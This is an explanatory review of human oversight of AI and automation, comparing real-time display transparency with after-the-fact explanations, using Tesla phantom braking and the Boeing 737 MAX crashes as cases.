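# Explainability and transparency in human oversight of AI: mental models and real-time situation awareness

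## What an overseer needs to know, and two ways of providing it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches over an AI system, judges its outputs or actions and can step in. The overseer might be a driver in a partly automated car, a doctor who reads a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis, or an operator in charge of several drones. Overseers need to know something about the system to judge it, and designers have two main ways of providing that knowledge. They can build a display that shows, while the system works, what it is doing and what it will do next. Or they can have the system give reasons for an output, usually after producing it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the first approach transparency and the second explainability.

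A car that brakes for no visible reason illustrates the difference. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, describes the typical complaint. While driver assistance is controlling the speed on a fast road, the car loses 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver sees no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many complaints involved sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not mean that no defect exists.

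Within those one to three seconds, a display could outline whatever the software had registered as an obstacle and show the speed the car was slowing to and that the detection was doubtful. The driver would not have time to read a paragraph of reasons, but could compare the outline with the empty road and press the accelerator at once. That evening, the driver could get an explanation of which camera image set off the braking, what in the image mattered, and on what sort of road it might happen again. NHTSA did not settle the cause, but it noted that some of the behavior in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A driver who learns this may well drive differently on the next sunny highway.

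### Situation awareness and mental models

In the moment, the driver lacks situation awareness, a current picture of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on research needs for military teams of people and AI, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements, here that the speed is falling, the lane is clear and a truck fills the mirror. Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean together, here that the car is braking for something that is not there and that the danger is behind. Level 3 is projection into the near future, here that the truck will be too close in two seconds unless the car speeds up. A driver can easily reach level 1 but not level 2, and feel the car slow without knowing why.

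The committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in military aviation and other domains, where situation awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence that an overseer's situation awareness matters, but it does not show that any particular display improves it.

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, what it can do and where it fails. It is built up through training, use and explanation, and it forms more slowly and lasts longer than situation awareness. People draw on it at every level of situation awareness. A driver who knows that shadows might trouble the cameras looks out for bridges and tree lines (perception). When the car brakes on an empty road, the same driver is more likely to suspect a false detection than a hidden hazard (comprehension), and expects the car to recover once it has passed the shadow (projection). Some of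 this needs no display, because the mental model fills in what the driver cannot see. A wrong mental model can mislead the driver in the same way. Someone who learned to drive an older car with radar may assume that the new one has detected a solid object, and let it brake.

Overseers need a correct mental model of how the automation works overall and a "situation model" that keeps up with what it is doing from moment to moment. Endsley asked for both in the National Academies' *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, the text of a 2019 conference panel. When the system changes, the mental model can stop matching what the system does. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected braking, and reports of it fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The updates may not account for the whole decline, since NHTSA also observed that complaints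 rose and fell with publicity. Still, a driver whose mental model dates from 2021 is prepared for a problem that now rarely occurs.

*Explainable and Transparent AI* (Endsley, 2019), a set of slides for the same 2019 meeting, lists the questions an overseer needs answered: what information the system has and lacks about the situation; what it is doing, toward what goal, and by what logic; what it will do in the near future; and whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions or the overseer needs to intervene. The overseer acts on the answer to the last question, which requires both a mental model of where the system tends to fail and the situation awareness to tell whether it is near such a point now. The slides close with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, with its automatic flight control function MCAS and the alert that warns pilots when the sensors for the angle of the wing to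 the airflow disagree.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes of advice

An overseer who has understood all this still has to decide whether to go along with the system. Researchers distinguish trust, the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, from reliance, the behavior of taking the advice or leaving the automation switched on. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) described two ways reliance goes wrong, which are misuse, or relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, and disuse, or rejecting capabilities it really has. They argued that trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, because people then go by trust instead of knowledge.

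So more trust is not always better. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) wrote that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency. If an interface reveals that a system is unreliable, trust should fall. They wanted calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. They described the behavior that should result using four terms from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise.

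| | Overseer accepts the advice | Overseer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| The AI is wrong | False alarm (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cases in which the AI was right. The correct rejection rate is the number of correct rejections divided by the number of cases in which it was wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, so both rates must be high. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, stresses that a person must be able to tell right advice from wrong and then act on the difference. Chen and colleagues also allowed for a fifth outcome, in which the overseer rejects wrong advice and then makes a different mistake. A simple count of acceptances does not show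 this outcome.

A single score can mislead. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, an overseer who accepts all its outputs will act correctly in 90% of cases while providing no oversight.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the same problem in an experiment where participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. When they saw only the overall advice, they accepted 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. When the screen also showed explanations and separate advice for each type of input data, they accepted 77.4% of the right advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice. The overall share of appropriate decisions therefore rose from 61.8% (0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8) to 66.9%, but only because participants had become readier to accept advice from an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right in half the trials and participants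 had accepted and rejected advice at the same rates, the share would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. If the AI had been right in less than about 47% of trials, the additional information would have lowered the share.

Many studies count differently, asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. The opposite failure occurs when someone starts with the wrong answer, sees right advice and keeps their original answer. This narrower count isolates the AI's influence because it leaves out people who would have made the same mistake unaided. But it requires a first answer, which a driver with two seconds to react has no time to give.

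Other common measures are how often people switch to the AI's answer and how far they shift toward it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures show how much people rely on AI, but not whether they were right to. The table above also simplifies matters because, as Lee and See noted, reliance on complex automation is often a matter of degree. An overseer may accept part of a plan and change the rest.

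### Display transparency and explainability

The two terms come from separate research communities. AI researchers were building programs that could explain themselves as early as the 1970s. MYCIN, a medical expert system, answered questions about its reasoning by showing the chain of rules it had followed. The neural networks that displaced such programs had no chain of rules to show, so the US defense research agency DARPA set up a program called Explainable AI to find substitutes. Human factors researchers, who had been studying pilots and other operators of automated systems, wrote about transparency or "observability."

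In her 2019 slides, Endsley describes explainability as often backward looking, focused on why, and separate from the system's actions and outputs. She describes transparency as working in real time, forming part of the operator's interface, and covering much more of what the operator needs for situation awareness. In the abstract of her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, on SKYbrary, she writes that display transparency is "current and prospective," whereas explainable AI is mainly retrospective and is used to build mental models.

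The 2022 National Academies committee, which Endsley chaired, drew this distinction most carefully. It divided "system transparency" into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency lets a person follow what the AI system is doing as it happens, and so is part of what supports situation awareness. Explainability provides backward-looking information about the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind the system's actions or recommendations. In the committee's account, explanations improve the person's mental model, which then supports situation awareness on later occasions. The committee also argued that displays should provide most of the support when time is short, but its definitions do not depend on that argument.

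The committee also allowed exceptions. A system can anticipate a question and give its reasons with a decision, or even before presenting it. The committee still counted this as an explanation after the fact, since the system had already made the decision. So "backward-looking" refers to the AI's decision, not the human's. When a program recommends a treatment and lists its reasons underneath, the explanation is backward-looking but reaches the doctor in time to affect the choice. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were of this type. The committee also accepted that an explanation may bear directly on the decision, along with the display, when people have enough time to review and digest it. Its other exception was that people sometimes ask for an explanation to check the reasoning, as a teacher does with a student, rather than to learn from it. Overseers presumably do this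 often.

Endsley's list of what an operator needs in real time includes the system's current goal and the logic behind its behavior, so the content of a live display can overlap with that of an explanation. The two differ mainly in when the information arrives and whether it is part of the working display. Other researchers distinguish transparency from explainability by what the information does. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, treats transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. By that standard, the outline of an obstacle on the car's screen is transparency, and a note on why the software registered an obstacle is explanation, even if both appear at the same time.

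The explanations that systems usually produce also fall short of the mental models they are supposed to build. At the 2019 panel, Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition observed that most machine-generated explanations were local (why did it decide that?) and few were global (how does it work?). A mental model is global knowledge, so a driver who hears why the car braked once still has to infer how the car behaves in general, and may infer wrongly.

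"Transparency" has other meanings that have little to do with the overseer's screen. In law and public policy it often means disclosure, perhaps to a regulator or the public, about an organization, its procedures or the data behind a system. In computer science a transparent model can be one simple enough for a person to read, sometimes called a "white box," unlike a neural network, whose workings are hard to follow. In robotics the word can mean nearly the reverse of Endsley's meaning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this sense "seeing-through," in which the remote control of a robot is so fast and immersive that the operator feels no machine in between. It contrasts this with "seeing-into," the sense that matters for oversight, in which the interface deliberately makes the automation visible.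 Hoffman thought transparency was a poor metaphor because something perfectly transparent cannot be seen, and preferred "apparency."

### What a display should show: the SAT model

Chen and colleagues turned Endsley's three levels into a guide for designing screens. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model uses the levels to sort the information that an agent (a system that acts with some independence) should give its operator. A 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues, in which an operator chose between two plans for sending out unmanned vehicles, gives an example of each level. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reproduces some of the experiment's screen messages.

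Level 1 of the SAT model covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions, which in the experiment meant the basic plan. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. For instance, the operator read that the drone Hawk was the fastest and that the vehicle Panther had technology for avoiding pedestrians. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty around both. At this level, the operator read that Hawk would probably arrive first and, in the fullest version, that the length of the search was uncertain and the agent was assuming a quick find.

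A live display can show an agent's reasons graphically instead of in sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which a larger icon means the vehicle will reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

Although the two schemes share the same numbering, Endsley's levels are states of a person's understanding, with the higher ones building on the lower, while the SAT levels are kinds of information on a screen. Chen and colleagues did not think that a display always needs all three. When time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected result (level 3). The driver of the braking car is in a similar position and could wait until later for the reasoning.

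The aim was a high rate of both hits and correct rejections. In 2014 this was a design proposal. Chen and colleagues called for experiments to compare transparent interfaces with one another and to find out how much the extra information would add to workload, the mental effort a task demands at a given moment.

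## The view that real-time displays should carry oversight

Endsley and the National Academies committee think that people who oversee fast-moving systems should rely mainly on the display, because they have little attention to spare. Following an explanation takes time and effort, and a pilot or drone operator is often busiest when the AI needs correcting. The committee therefore left long explanations to quieter periods, before a decision or in a review afterwards, when they can improve the operator's mental model for later use.

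The committee offered this as its opinion about military operations and similar work, and did not base it on an experiment comparing displays with explanations. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to any job with real-time decisions, and warns that people would soon be overloaded if they had to examine the factors behind each AI action.

She also doubts that overseers know when they need help. The more automation does, and the more reliably, the less likely the people watching are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies also found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, improved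 their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. An explanation that appears only on request is little use to someone who does not realize they need it. A display is already in view, although Endsley concedes that even a good one may fail people whose attention is elsewhere.

Explanations may also fail to produce the better mental models that the committee expects. Endsley reports that Druce and colleagues, in DARPA's Explainable AI program, saw people readily form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and then cling to them. She still lists explainability as a requirement for AI systems, because people need some way to learn what a system can and cannot do. But she thinks existing methods have often served developers better than users.

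### When the system changes

Building a mental model is worth the effort only while the system stays roughly the same. In her 2019 slides, Endsley pointed out that learning systems may change every month, every week or even every day, and concluded that designers "can't just train once and be done." The National Academies committee added that there may be little time for training, and that manufacturers can update even traditional automation remotely, with hardly any notice to the operator. A display has an advantage here because it draws on the current system. If an update makes a car brake earlier, the display still shows the correct planned speed even though what the driver learned last month is out of date.

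The division of labor can change too, sometimes within a single shift. The National Academies committee expected future teams to pass tasks between people and AI according to who could do them better at the time. An operator can learn a fixed division once and keep it as part of the mental model, but needs current information to track who is doing what when the division keeps changing.

This argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning during use, since nobody can train users on behavior that does not exist yet. It is weaker for a system that changes only when the developer releases a new version, because the developer knows the date of the change and can tell users beforehand. The National Academies committee called for research on quick ways to tell people how and when an AI's behavior had changed, perhaps by comparison with what they already understood. Such a notice corrects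 the mental model rather than just making up for its gaps as a display does. The committee expected mental models to have gaps whatever anyone did, so it wanted more of both displays and explanations.

A display also cannot reveal a weakness that the system cannot detect in itself. The committee asked for particular attention to AI systems that are close to the limit of what they can handle and do not recognize it. It also recorded the rival view that people under pressure are too overloaded to evaluate an AI while they work.

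### What the display should show

The committee collected the main points of earlier studies and sorted them by level of situation awareness to make a list of display contents. The table gives the items that matter most to an overseer, with invented examples for the car that brakes on an empty road.

| Content | What the driver might see |
|---|---|
| State and mode | Driver assistance is on and braking |
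| Goal | Keep clear of an obstacle ahead |
| Plan | Slow from 70 to 55 mph |
| Progress | Now at 63 mph |
| Data in use | Cameras only, with an outline around the detected object |
| Limits | Detection is less reliable among hard shadows |
| Ability to handle what comes next | More shadows in the next mile, so be ready to take over |
| Uncertainty | The object may not be real |

The committee also included the reasons behind the system's behavior, the predicted results of its actions and, following some researchers, its record of reliability. Unlike the other items, a display of the data in use lets the overseer spot what the system is failing to take into account.

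Uncertainty needs more than one entry, since a system can be sure of one thing and unsure of another. The committee adopted a model by Endsley and Jones with four levels:

- Data uncertainty comes from missing, old, noisy or conflicting data, or from a sensor that may be unreliable. Sun glare on a camera is an example.
- Comprehension uncertainty comes from the algorithms that combine and classify the data. The camera may have a clear picture of a dark patch that could be a shadow or a piece of tire.
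- Projection uncertainty concerns what will happen next, such as whether the truck behind will slow down in time.
- Decision uncertainty concerns whether the chosen action will have the desired result. Even if the object is real, hard braking may swap a collision in front for one behind.

With a single confidence score, the driver would not know which of these was in doubt, and so whether to look at the road or in the mirror. How best to show confidence is an open question. Endsley and a colleague found in 1994 that the format alone changed how long people took to decide.

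In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley also sorts the contents by three kinds of awareness the overseer needs. Taskwork awareness covers the world and the system under control, which for a driver means the road, the traffic and the car's speed. Agent awareness covers what the AI perceives, how it interprets that, what it intends to do and how well it can cope. Teamwork awareness covers how the person and the AI divide and coordinate the work. An overseer can have the first two and lack the third. For example, a driver might see the traffic clearly and know that the driver assistance is working properly, yet wait for it to make a lane change that the driver is supposed to make.

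For agent awareness, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) offers a shorter set of questions that a person should be able to answer before trusting a system in a particular situation. Is it working? Is it getting good data? Is it operating within the conditions its programmers planned for? Will its actions serve the person's goals? These questions fit a fast situation better than the committee's list, because a driver with two seconds to react cannot read eight entries. The committee also admitted that the studies behind its list varied too widely to establish which kinds of information were most valuable in real time.

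### From goals to a display

Endsley chooses what a display should show through a process called SA-Oriented Design (SA stands for situation awareness). Designers first list the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. They design the screen only after these steps. The National Academies committee noted that designers had long used systematic methods of this kind to work out information needs in military aviation and command and control.

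In her talk on SKYbrary, Endsley demonstrates the process using automated driving in a Tesla. In her 2018 slides, she also evaluates a Tesla against the process's design principles. According to the slides, the interface to any automation should present the required information clearly and prominently signal the automation's state, its modes and the conditions at which it reaches its limits. It should also support the driver when they switch the automation on and when it unexpectedly returns control.

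The phantom braking case illustrates how the steps connect. One of the driver's goals is to avoid a collision from either direction, so when the car brakes unexpectedly, the driver must decide whether to let it brake or press the accelerator. This decision requires all three levels of situation awareness about both the truck behind and the object ahead, and a display based on this analysis would show the two together. An engineer who started from the braking software might well leave out the truck if the software didn't use it. The display can omit confidence scores for parked cars and road signs, since no decision at that moment depends on them.

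Interviews with users suggest that drivers could use better information about the limits of driving automation. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analyzed 103 interviews with people who used Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta. The systems fell short of drivers' safety expectations partly because of the technology's limits and partly because of bad weather or inadequate roads. A display showing how well the system can handle upcoming conditions would address that gap. However, the interviews did not test any new display, and the researchers recruited mainly through online groups of Tesla enthusiasts, so other drivers may differ.

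SA-Oriented Design also depends on designers foreseeing the decisions people will face. If they assume nobody will need to diagnose a piece of automation, the analysis will not produce a display for diagnosing it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Endsley uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when that display is missing. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional automation rather than AI because it followed fixed rules and did not learn. The accidents are therefore relevant to how people oversee automation in general, but they cannot confirm any claim about machine learning.

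Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. When a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the trim, the setting of the horizontal tail. Endsley (2019), in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her testimony to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, explains that MCAS relied on one sensor and could engage repeatedly. A version that Boeing had built for a US Air Force tanker compared two sensors and engaged only once. The sensor was wrong on both flights. MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

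The Lion Air pilots had no mental model of MCAS because nobody had told them about it. House investigators found that Boeing had described it to Southwest Airlines in 2014, in two slides of a 75-page presentation. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A few hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for permission to delete MCAS from the crew manual, arguing that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew." He meant that pilots would never notice it, which is almost the opposite of what Endsley means by the word. The investigators could not establish whether he knew of the redesign. The FAA agreed to the deletion.

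The redesign also shows that a mental model can become outdated even when the system doesn't learn. The 2014 slides described MCAS as inactive in normal operation and as moving the trim wheel only a little. A pilot who had memorized them would have expected a much milder system than the one that went into service.

Nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was acting, and Boeing had rejected an indicator light. An alert called AOA (angle of attack) DISAGREE should have warned the pilots about the faulty sensor. According to FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max crew not alerted to sensor misalignment*, the alert appeared if the left and right angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft they differed by 21 degrees. But the alert worked only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which Boeing sold as an option, and the Lion Air crew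 did not get the alert. Boeing had discovered in 2017, a few months after deliveries began, that the MAX's display software did not implement the alert correctly.

The pilots received other alerts, about disagreements in airspeed and altitude. These were side effects of the bad sensor, and Endsley thinks they distracted the crews from the real problem and added to their work. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, wrote a 2019 report on the effects of multiple alerts and the assumptions about pilots' reactions in safety assessments. More information in the cockpit could easily have made matters worse. In Endsley's view, the crews needed one unambiguous message about MCAS, along with the sensor data it was using, so that they could check it themselves.

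They had very little time to work it out unaided. In Boeing's tests of runaway trim, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and its engineers judged that a delay of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic.

### Displays, training or both

The Lion Air crew had neither a display nor training, so their crash cannot show which would have helped more. The Ethiopian crash is slightly better evidence. By then the FAA had issued an emergency directive, and the crew followed it by switching off the electric trim. But the engines stayed near takeoff power, and the rising speed made it much harder to move the trim by hand. Endsley thinks the pilots had probably lost track of their airspeed. After holding the nose up by force for about two and a half minutes, they turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

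The crew on that flight had correct airspeed and altitude readings available. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the bad sensor did not affect the first officer's instruments, which disagreed with the captain's. The crew had the data for perception, Endsley's first level, but nothing on the displays to help them reach the second, comprehension. Written instructions had not been enough to get them there either. This is only weak evidence against training, because Endsley considers a written notice insufficient. She wants pilots to practice detecting, diagnosing and recovering from the failure, ideally in a simulator.

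Other evidence in her testimony is mixed on the value of training. In a NASA study, pilots had an 86% probability of responding correctly to the "textbook" emergencies they had trained for, but only 7% for those they had not. That is a strong argument for training, although untrained emergencies may also be harder. But when researchers recreated a different automation accident, 10 out of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. Endsley concludes that training cannot make up for poor design in the long run.

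She proposes seven design principles that could have prevented the accidents. They include training to give pilots an accurate mental model, as well as a display of what MCAS was doing and the data behind it. An indicator light would have meant little to a pilot who had never heard of MCAS. The accidents therefore support her claim that overseers need current information, but they do not support relying on displays in place of prior understanding.

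Her first principle, to make the automation reliable, concerns neither, and the official remedies began there too. The first safety issues listed in the FAA (2022) review are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading and never applies more trim than the pilot can override with the control column. It also revised its manuals and pilot training. Because MCAS could put the aircraft beyond recovery in ten seconds, it made sense to reduce how much depended on the overseer before improving what the overseer could see.

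Indonesia's official investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying that there were nine contributing factors and that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The factors, some of which World of Aviation reproduces, include the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training and the missing AOA DISAGREE alert. The investigators listed the alert mainly because of its role in maintenance rather than in split-second decisions. Because it never appeared during flight with the faulty sensor, the crew could not report it and the mechanics could not use it to help find the fault.

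## The view that understanding should be built before and after the work

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, agrees with Endsley that overseers are short of attention, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. People hand work to machines because they lack the time or attention to do it all themselves, and reading a display during the work uses some of the attention this frees. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argued that automation usually cannot save people mental effort if they must also know everything it is doing and why. An operator who lets a drone fly itself to watch a convoy gains little if following the drone's goals, reasons and predictions takes as much attention as flying it.

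Miller warns that at the busiest moments people will take in only part of what a display shows, and that it may distract them disastrously from everything else. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much workload displays add, but some objections to relying on them apply regardless of the amount. An aircraft cannot send data to a display while an enemy is jamming its radio, and data from a spacecraft far from Earth is out of date when it arrives. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, add that an AI system may act faster than an operator can read, and that people under heavy load have little capacity left to learn how the system works. A good display might help a busy operator through one shift without making them better prepared for the next.

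Miller's alternative is displaced transparency, which means giving people information about the system before or after the work instead of during it. This includes training, planning and briefings beforehand, and debriefings and explanations afterward. At these quieter times, the overseer can learn much of what the SAT model requires an agent to show. For example, a supervisor and an agent can agree on the goal in advance, and a debriefing can cover the reasons for a decision.

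### The reconnaissance mission

Miller illustrates the idea with a simple reconnaissance mission by an aircraft that flies itself. Before takeoff, the supervisor sets a plan with it. The aircraft will fly to the search area in the first hour and search in the second. At the two-hour mark, it will monitor the target for another hour if it has found one, and otherwise fly on to an exit point. Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor has heard nothing since takeoff but can still answer a question at each level of the SAT model.

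| SAT level | Question | Answer from the plan at minute 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the aircraft doing? | Flying to the search area, and about three quarters of the way there |
| 2 | Why? | To begin the search |
| 3 | What comes next? | It will start searching in 15 minutes |

The supervisor learned this before the mission, when there was more attention to spare. During the mission, the aircraft has to report only departures from the plan, and the reports can be short because the supervisor understands their consequences. For example, if a headwind cuts the aircraft's ground speed by a fifth, the flight to the search area will take 75 minutes instead of 60. Once the aircraft reports the headwind, the supervisor can work out that the search will start 15 minutes late and that less fuel may be left for monitoring.

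The plan also helps the supervisor understand reports that would otherwise need an explanation. If the aircraft reports after two hours that it is monitoring, the supervisor can infer that it found a target, because the plan includes no other reason to monitor. A supervisor who missed the earlier message about the target will be surprised, but can quickly learn about it by asking "Why are you monitoring?"

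The plan already gives the supervisor some of the items that the National Academies committee wanted on a display: the goal, the next steps and a basis for estimating progress. The supervisor still needs a message to learn what data the aircraft is using now, how uncertain it currently is and whether it can cope with what lies ahead.

Endsley's argument that systems change too fast for mental models to keep up applies less to briefings than to training. An operator might train once a year but plan every mission, so a briefing can cover last night's software update, though not anything the system learns after takeoff.

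Barber and colleagues proposed spreading information for operators of a system that defends against small drones across training, briefing, operation and review. The existing software ranks possible responses to each drone by a weighted score of factors such as threat and time. It does not show why a response is unavailable, and under certain conditions it may respond on its own, which can confuse operators who do not know those conditions. In the proposed version, operators would learn the system's purpose and design in training and how it approaches the task in a briefing. During operation, they could call up the list of permitted responses to a particular drone, and afterward they would review what the system did. They could also adjust the amount of information in each phase. The experiment to test this design had not yet been run, so it is not known whether this form of displaced transparency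 works.

### Evidence from human teams

Miller's evidence comes mainly from teams of people. He observes that high-performing teams in critical work often communicate less, and less explicitly, than teams whose members are less used to each other. He draws on *Adaptive Team Coordination*, in which Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained teams to change how they coordinated under stress. Teams coordinate explicitly when members ask for what they need, and implicitly when members use a shared mental model of the task and of each other's jobs to anticipate each other's needs. The trained teams improved on their earlier performance and outperformed a control group, and the measurements suggested that more efficient use of mental models was one reason.

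Researchers track the shift with an "anticipation ratio," which compares the information teammates volunteer with the information they request. A ratio above one means they volunteered more than they requested (Butchibabu, 2016). Butchibabu also reports that Entin and Serfaty found an association between more implicit coordination and fewer errors under heavy workload. This is a correlation, and better teams may find it easier to coordinate without talking.

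A US Navy experiment from the early 1990s, probably the one behind the 1999 paper, shows what the training involved. Teams of five ran a simulated combat information center, the room from which a warship's officers follow nearby ships and aircraft. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes how the tactical action officer periodically gave the others an assessment of the situation. They then needed to pass on only relevant information that departed from it. Miller's aircraft follows the same rule. But the officer gave these assessments during the task, so the Navy teams did not depend on a picture formed beforehand. They kept a shared model current with short live updates, which is closer to a compromise between Miller's and Endsley's views than to either view alone.

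The results also leave some doubt about when the training helps most. Serfaty (1996) reports in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* that the training improved the performance of the 60 officers who took part, especially under high stress. Green analyzed six teams, only two of them controls, at one of the two sites. He also found that the training worked, but found no conclusive effect of stress level. Miller's argument depends on the benefit holding when people are busiest, and six teams are too few to show whether it does.

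Good teams sometimes say more than weaker ones. *Analysis of Team Communications* (Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple, 1999) summarizes a flight simulator study by Judith Orasanu in which the captains of the better airline crews stated more plans and intentions, gave more explanations and voiced more warnings or predictions. This supports Miller if the captains did most of their explaining before the busy moments, but counts against him if they did it during them. The paper also lists skills that researchers had taught to teams with good results under high workload. Two of these, planning ahead and using idle periods, amount to displaced transparency.

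As evidence for building understanding after the work, Miller cites a meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli of 46 samples and 2,136 people, in which debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. These debriefings were again among people, who can ask each other what they were thinking and usually get an answer that makes sense.

Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, have adopted something similar to debriefing. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), some early adopters who build systems of several language-model agents said developers turn to transparency when a system behaves unexpectedly. They valued step-by-step records that let them jump back to the relevant point. But *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites a finding that developers struggled to diagnose problems from long raw logs. The cited work produced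 DiLLS, a system that first shows the overall plan and status, then lets the developer open individual actions when needed. Knowing the plan helps the developer make sense of the details, much as it does for Miller's supervisor.

### Why a display needs a mental model behind it

Psychologists who study explanation put mental models first for a different reason, which is that an overseer with the wrong idea of a system will misread its display even with plenty of time. Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, who worked on DARPA's Explainable AI program, treat understanding an AI system as a kind of sensemaking. In Klein's theory of sensemaking, people fit what they see into a frame, such as a story or a map, which then guides what they notice and how they interpret it. When something does not fit, they may adjust or replace the frame, but they may also explain it away.

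Two supervisors might see the word "monitoring" on a display and understand it differently. One knows that the aircraft monitors only when it has found a target. The other thinks it is circling while it waits for instructions, and orders it home. The display is accurate, and adding the aircraft's position and speed would not help, because a waiting aircraft also circles. The second supervisor needs to learn, preferably before the mission, that "monitoring" means the aircraft has found a target.

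On this view, an explanation works if it changes what a person expects the system to do in other cases. Someone can find an explanation clear and satisfying without learning what to expect in those cases. If people readily form inaccurate mental models and cling to them, as Druce and colleagues observed, it is better to explain the system before they first use it than to correct their beliefs later.

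The argument shows that overseers need a mental model, but not that a mental model is enough. The first supervisor understands the rule perfectly but still cannot know whether the aircraft has found a target unless it sends a message.

### How researchers measure a mental model

Asking people to predict what a system will do is a better test of their understanding than asking whether they understand it, since they may be wrong about that as well. The experimenter describes a new situation, or pauses a simulation, and asks what the system will do next. In the reconnaissance mission, the pause might come ten minutes before the decision point, after the camera has picked up a blurred shape that may be the target. Participants predict whether the aircraft will stay or leave, say how sure they are, and explain their prediction. The experimenter compares the predictions with what the aircraft does.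 The explanations help to separate people who understand the rule from those who guessed.

Prediction scores can overstate how well participants understand a system if the system is right in most of the test cases. Suppose an image classifier is right in 30 of 40 cases. A participant who can classify all the images correctly, and assumes the system will do the same, predicts its output in 30 cases and scores 75%, but predicts none of its ten errors, which are what an overseer most needs to anticipate. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring predictions separately for the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

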